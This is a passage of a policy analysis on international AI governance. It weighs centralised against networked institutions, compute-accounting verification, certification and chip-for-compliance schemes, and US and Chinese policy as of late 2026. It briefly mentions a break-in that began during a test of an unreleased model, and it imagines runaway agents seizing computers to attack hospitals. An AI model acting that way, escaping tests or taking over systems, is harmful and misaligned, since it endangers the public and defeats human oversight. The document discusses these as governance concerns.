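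*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to compare one central body with many. One advantage of a central body is the authority to settle contradictions. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to correct this. A similar contradiction could arise in AI governance if WAICO promoted publishing model weights while another body tried to stop dangerous models from spreading.

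A central body has authority only if powerful states give it some. Cihon and colleagues point out that the United States backed the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO, and that the strength of these bodies may simply have reflected American power. A central AI body that the United States or China opposed could not stop a developer in that country from releasing a dangerous model.

One institution would also cost less to take part in than many. Small countries cannot send experts to every meeting, and each body needs its own machine learning specialists. Lower costs matter for fairness, and for safety where a small country hosts large data centres. They do less to prevent dangerous releases, because the countries with frontier developers can already afford to attend.

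The main argument against a central body is that large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. Frontier models would change many times during a negotiation of that length. Such delay counts strongly against asking every country to approve detailed safety rules, but not against an agreement among the few countries that have frontier developers.

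A central body may also be brittle. If it adopts a bad rule, the rule applies to every member, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. A body founded in 2023 might have built its rules around chatbot tests, and the testing institutes later found that these did not transfer easily to agents. Cihon and colleagues suggest ways to limit this danger, such as regular renegotiation and rules that expire unless members renew them. They warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

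International agreements also have to trade wide membership against strict duties, which put some countries off. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. The choice is easier for frontier safety in the short term, because a strict agreement among a few countries could cover most of the risk. It becomes harder as more developers learn to build dangerous models and as published weights spread. A small agreement would then need a way to add members without weakening its rules.

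Forum shopping can help governments get past a deadlock. Campaigners who could not get a ban on landmines through the existing UN talks helped start separate negotiations, which led to the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the treaty still led to mines being cleared in other countries. An AI safety treaty without the United States and China would achieve much less, because most frontier developers would be outside it.

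Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only networks of institutions can keep up with AI, and that governments should expand these networks instead of consolidating them. Their case is strongest for research and testing, where several teams can try different methods and copy the best one. It is weaker for a limit on dangerous releases, because one country's experiment with lax rules exposes people in every country to the risk.

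Different rules can still work together. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion among officials and experts. The participants did not think the number of institutions was itself a problem, and warned that making all rules the same could reduce them to the weakest version that everyone accepts. They preferred common definitions and tests, so that governments could recognise one another's assessments while keeping their own rules. Conflicting requirements burden small organisations most.

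This approach would suit the EU, California and China on incident reports, where one investigation can already serve several regulators. It would help less in countries that do not require tests. Tanner and colleagues report that participants thought most differences concerned language and infrastructure, not underlying goals. That view is hard to reconcile with the dispute between the EU and the United States over whether to regulate frontier developers.

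A middle course is to strengthen the existing weak regime complex, for example by giving its institutions more money and closer links. This can help when governments share an aim but their institutions work badly, as when two institutes run the same safety test in incompatible ways. It can do little when governments want different things. Better links between the testing network and Chinese institutes would improve safety measurements but would not make the United States willing to sell China more chips.

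*The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that whether overlapping institutions help or harm can depend on why governments turn the overlap into open conflict. If the United States and China disagreed about how to test a model, competition between their tests might produce a better test. If each instead wanted tests that favoured its own companies, the competition would give other countries less reason to trust either country's results.

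Cihon and colleagues proposed watching whether institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without a central authority. In the months after the accidents of July 2026, the AI Office questioned developers, the United States and China agreed to set up their channel, and the Paris Call included a promise of outside testing. These steps took less time than most treaty negotiations. But none of them requires a developer outside the EU to pass a safety test before releasing a model, so one lax jurisdiction could still endanger the rest.

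## What a leading AI state would have to supply

A country with lax rules on frontier AI has little reason to tighten them when others ask, because its developers keep the profits while much of the danger falls on people elsewhere. A leading state that wants common rules would have to make them worth adopting, and six goods would help it do so.

| Good | Public or club good? | Who could supply it? |
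|---|---|---|
| A safety law that others could adopt | Public, since anyone can copy a published law | Any capable regulator, but above all a state with frontier developers |
| Tests and verification that rivals trust | Public for the methods, club for the results | The United States and China together, or a body both accept |
| Access to chips and models | Club, except for models with published weights | The United States and its chipmaking partners, and China for its own products |
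| Incident warnings and security help | Club, until someone publishes them | States with frontier developers or large cloud companies |
| Limits on the leader's discretion | Club, if they protect only members | Only the leader |
| Money and training for states with little AI | Mostly club | Any rich state, or an international fund |

A leading AI state can reward compliance only with something it can withhold, such as access to chips. It cannot withhold a safety law it has already published, but the law makes joining easier because other governments do not have to write their own.

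### Why safety itself is a poor reward

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the free-rider problem to AI accidents and misuse. A government that refuses to join a safety agreement still benefits if the agreement prevents a disaster, so the promise of a safer world will not persuade it to sign.

What a leader has to do depends on how countries' efforts combine. Sometimes a single success is enough. If one laboratory found a reliable way to prove that a model was safe, every other laboratory could use it. The United States might pay for such research alone and still gain more than it spent, like the state with half the benefit in the earlier example. Sometimes the total effort matters, as when many countries apply the same testing standards. And sometimes one careless developer can endanger everyone. If that developer is in another country,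 the leader has to change what happens there, because spending more at home won't remove the danger.

Sharing safety research can also strengthen a rival, since a method that helps engineers understand a model may help them build a more capable one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox. They are less concerned about sharing incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content, which a leading state could give to everyone, including China.

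They also worry that calling safety a global public good could let the leading developers off lightly by making it everybody's responsibility. The concern is reasonable, because a country like Kenya can do very little about a model trained in California.

### A safety law that others could adopt

A leading state cannot credibly ask other countries to restrain their AI developers while its own remain unrestrained. The United States has state laws on frontier AI but no federal one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

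| Proposal | Who would check models? | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

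The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would let the government's testing institute require companies to keep meaningful human oversight and limit the growth of their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues judge that the institute could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

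Other governments could copy some of these ideas more easily than others. A country with frontier laboratories can place evaluators inside the companies, but Chile could not send officials into an office in San Francisco. Independent organisations could test a model once and report to several governments, so the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts offer a better template for countries without developers. Those countries would still have to trust assessors chosen by the American government. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo thinks disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates, which makes them the most likely parts to pass.

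A government that copies a law also copies its gaps. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

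California may act before Congress. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that in November the state's governor recommended emergency shutdown powers, continuous oversight by independent evaluators and a possible cap on the computing power that companies let AI systems use for AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to follow through. California could therefore supply a law worth copying, but not much else, because only the federal government can license chip exports or conclude treaties.

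### Verification that a rival could trust

If the United States and China both adopted strict laws, each would want proof that the other was enforcing them, but neither would let the other examine its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for computing power instead. A government would declare what its large data centres were doing, and inspectors would check that all of it was permitted. If they could account for all large-scale use of chips, no capacity would remain for a forbidden training run. Tracking compute would also reveal less about a company's work than tracking electricity or algorithms. The proposal has six largely independent layers of checks, ranging from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several.

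*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into finding the chips, checking that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirming that model test results are authentic.

To find the chips, governments could start with a register of who owns them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin one. Inspectors could then check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the round trip. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A slow response is less conclusive, because the chip might be far away or have a poor connection.

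Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a company has secretly moved 1,000 of its 20,000 registered chips, a sample of 100 has a 99 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing. If it has moved only 200, the chance falls to 63 per cent, but 200 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

A monitor could check how a data centre is using its chips by sending coded challenges to a random sample of them. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with undeclared work. The monitor would learn nothing about the content of that work, which makes the method easier for companies and armed forces to accept. Test results would also need to be authenticated, because a company could submit a harmless model for testing and release a different one. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights, like the fingerprints described earlier for log files,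 could show whether they were the same.

All of this depends on knowing where the large clusters are. A state could build a secret data centre with smuggled or domestically made chips that never appeared in a register. Belfield also concedes that compute-based rules would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for huge clusters.

No such system exists yet. The closest thing to it is a commercial measure. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help the United States enforce its export controls, but China has no reason to trust a check that an American company runs. A system for both countries would need hardware and software that engineers from each could examine.

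### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would use trade to spread safety rules. It would work as follows:

1. A few states found the organisation and agree on minimum standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws, and its enforcement of them, meet the standards. It certifies countries, not companies.
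3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified ones.
4. They can also stop exporting AI chips to uncertified countries.
5. Countries that want the trade tighten their rules and apply for certification.

International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already assess governments in a similar way. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal, Trager, Kreps and Harack argue that even a very partial agreement among a few major states could spread like this. Governments would keep control of their own companies, which makes the design easier to accept than a global regulator. Any state with a large market could also help lead it, so the European Union would have more influence than it does over chips.

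The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. The ban would be more practical for chatbots and cloud services, where the customer deals directly with the model or its provider.

The United States is a bigger difficulty because, without a federal safety law, it might fail any demanding standard. Certified countries would then have to ban products that contain American AI, which few governments would agree to do. The founders would have to wait for Congress to pass such a law, certify American states separately, or set standards low enough for the United States to meet.

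### Chips for countries that comply

Belfield's design relies on chips instead of imports. It borrows from the nuclear regime by pairing an inspection agency with limits on exports:

1. Governments make developers give notice of very large training runs, protect their models from theft, report how they use large data centres and submit models to testing before release.
2. Testing institutes and summits turn these national rules into common safeguards.
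3. An International AI Agency monitors compliance, remotely at first and later through visits to data centres. It also helps its members benefit from AI.
4. Chip-producing countries sign a Secure Chips Agreement and refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to countries that the agency has not found compliant.

A country that lost access could regain it by complying. The agency would examine individual companies and data centres, while the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would mainly assess governments. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

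Chips are a suitable reward for compliance because they soon go out of date, so a country cannot stockpile them and then ignore the rules. Their supply is also more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. By Belfield's count, each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production have between one and three. Belfield also suggests a more ambitious arrangement: the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, giving allies a share in the models as well as access to chips.

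The nuclear precedent suggests that AI institutions would be slow to set up. The IAEA began work in 1957 but agreed on its model for full inspections only in the early 1970s. Belfield thought the AI institutions might take years or decades. Governments could move faster by starting with the chip register and remote checks, which do not require a new agency.

### Warnings, money and restraint

The incident channel serves only the United States and China, but many more countries need help with security. Belfield cites a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, for rating how well a company protects its models from theft. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs.

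Warnings and security help are technically club goods, but a leading state would be unwise to withhold them. If the United States refused to tell an uncertified country about a flaw that runaway agents were exploiting, the agents could take over computers there and use them to attack American hospitals. A leading state should therefore give urgent warnings to everyone and reserve deeper cooperation, such as joint security work at data centres, for countries that comply.

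Countries with little AI need money and trained staff before they can enforce anything. Blomquist and colleagues compare them to developing countries in climate negotiations, who feared that emissions limits would stop them from industrialising. The UN climate convention addressed this fear through "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries accept heavier duties. An AI agreement could likewise exempt Senegal from licensing frontier training runs, which nobody conducts there, but still require it to register any large data centre. In 2024, the French government's AI commission suggested a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. For now, most such help comes from the United States and China.

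Limits on the leading state's discretion cost little money but greatly reduce its freedom to act. The United States could grant chip licences for a fixed term, give long notice of changes, or let an independent panel decide whether a country had complied. A president can withdraw an ordinary regulation, so a promise in a law or treaty would be more convincing. Buyers have almost no such protection now, as the November 2026 rule showed.

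### How a middle-sized state might choose

Imagine a country with large data centres but no frontier developer. The United States offers it chips and models if it adopts safety rules, and China makes a different offer with fewer conditions. The American offer is worth:

access + extra safety − compliance cost − (chance of exploitation × loss if it happens)

Extra safety includes only what the country would miss by staying out, such as joint security work. Exploitation means the United States adds new demands once the country depends on American chips.

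Say that access is worth 60, extra safety 10 and compliance costs 20. The country would lose 60 if the United States exploited it, and thinks there is an even chance that this will happen. The American offer is then worth 60 + 10 − 20 − 30, or 20. China's offer is worth 30, so the country chooses China. The other rows show what could change its mind:

| Situation | Expected loss from exploitation | Compliance cost | Value of American offer | Value of Chinese offer | Choice |
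|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the United States | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | China |
| A credible limit cuts the chance of exploitation to 20 per cent | 12 | 20 | 38 | 30 | United States |
| The limit remains, but China offers better chips | 12 | 20 | 38 | 45 | China |
| The United States also pays half the compliance cost | 12 | 10 | 48 | 45 | United States |

With the original Chinese offer, the country joins the United States only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is below one in three. Once China offers better chips, that threshold falls to one in twelve, unless the United States improves its offer in some other way. A leader with a strong rival therefore has to be more trustworthy than one without.

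Better Chinese chips would also give the country an alternative supplier if the United States exploited it. If this halved its possible loss to 30, the value of the American offer in the third row would rise from 38 to 44, almost enough to match China's. Competition can thus make it less risky for a state to depend on the leader, even as it reduces the advantage of the leader's offer over rival offers.

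The example assumes that the country must choose. If it could accept the American offer and still use Chinese training and open-weight models worth 15, the third-row value of joining the United States would be 53, more than China's 45. An exclusivity rule like the one in the State Department's draft letter would drive this country away. The rule would make sense only if the United States gained more from keeping Chinese influence out than it lost by having fewer members.

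The numbers are invented, and no government could measure a fear of exploitation that precisely. But they illustrate why a leading state might gain more from a promise it cannot easily break than from a larger supply of chips.

### Is the United States willing?

On 19 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that President Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This was consistent with his earlier policy. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order he signed in June lets developers give the government access to advanced models before release but rules out mandatory licensing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that in September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relied mainly on voluntary measures such as safety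 audits.

In practice the administration has been stricter than this suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A White House task force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. These steps could make American models safer. But other countries cannot copy a system that depends on private dealings between the White House and a few companies, or rely on it to continue.

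Congress will be more favourable to regulation from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a united Democratic Party would still need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December, Celeste Maloy of Utah. A binding law is therefore unlikely soon unless Trump accepts it or another serious accident changes Republicans' minds.

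American chip policy is no closer to what Belfield proposes. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped, according to records that a congressional committee released in November. The published conditions did not cover safety. Congress may now go to the other extreme. Lau and colleagues report that the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and that lawmakers want to add parts of the Act to the annual defence bill. The ban would limit the president's discretion, but it would not reassure Malaysia about its own supply and would leave China with nothing to gain from complying.

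The United States can therefore supply most of the six goods but has so far been unwilling to offer them as a package. Its position is closer to the one it held in the 1930s than to Britain's at that time.

### China as a supplier

On the same test, China is stronger in some goods and weaker in others:

| Good | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety law | Three federal proposals and some state laws | Binding rules for public AI services, mainly on content |
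| Tests and verification | A well-connected institute with a nationalist mission | Research bodies outside the international network |
| Chips and models | The best chips, on changeable terms | Few chips to export, but free open-weight models |
| Warnings and security help | A channel with China | A channel with the United States |
| Limits on itself | No lasting limits on chip licensing | A treaty organisation, but no lasting limits on mineral exports |
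| Money and training | Aid and export finance, mainly for partners | 5,000 training places and WAICO's programmes |

China has done more to offer poorer countries a formal place in an institution. It can also restrain its own developers without waiting for a divided legislature. But other countries would find it hard to check whether it had done so, because China has few independent courts, newspapers or auditors that could expose a failure.

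China's best offer, open-weight models, is also the least useful for enforcing rules, because China cannot withdraw them from a country that ignores safety standards. It could withhold chips from such a country if it had enough to export. Even then it might not, because a supplier trying to win customers from the United States gains by asking less of them.

The same temptation would affect the United States. If each power relaxed its conditions to attract customers, safety rules would be the easiest to give up. The nuclear suppliers resisted a similar temptation by agreeing on common conditions, and the United States and China could do the same for very large chip sales. They could still compete on price and quality and keep their own partners, as long as neither sold to a data centre that refused basic security measures or would not account for its chips.

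### Why states might still refuse

Open-weight models already meet many of the needs of a middle-sized state, which makes access to American models less valuable. But governments still need chips to run them, so Chinese chips are a greater threat to American influence than open-weight models are. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years if not decades from making its own supply chain. If it is only years away, the United States should trade access for commitments soon. But other states can make the same forecast, and may sign only short agreements while they wait for a second supplier.

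A country could also comply with every condition on training and still download a dangerous model that someone else had released, so an agreement on chips would need a rule on publishing weights as well.

Conditions could push some states towards China, as they do in the first row of the example. The risk is smaller if the conditions apply only where the danger is. Belfield estimates that the best AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so the rules would not affect most buyers of computing equipment. A country that hosts data centres with these chips would have to account for them and protect them, but if it had no frontier developers, it wouldn't need an American-style regulator to oversee them.

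The suspicion that safety rules are a cover for dominance is harder to answer because it is partly justified. The American testing institute's mission includes dominance in international standards. Belfield accepts that a chip agreement could seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to others. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their proposal, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found recurring exclusions for defence and national security in national rules. A leading state could therefore hold every country's civilian developers to strict standards while exempting its own armed forces.

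No wording would remove this suspicion, but the leader could reduce it by accepting the inspections it asks of others. In the nuclear case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the United States to admit inspectors, and countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that their nuclear industries would carry a burden that American companies escaped. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. A similar offer for AI would let foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre in Virginia.
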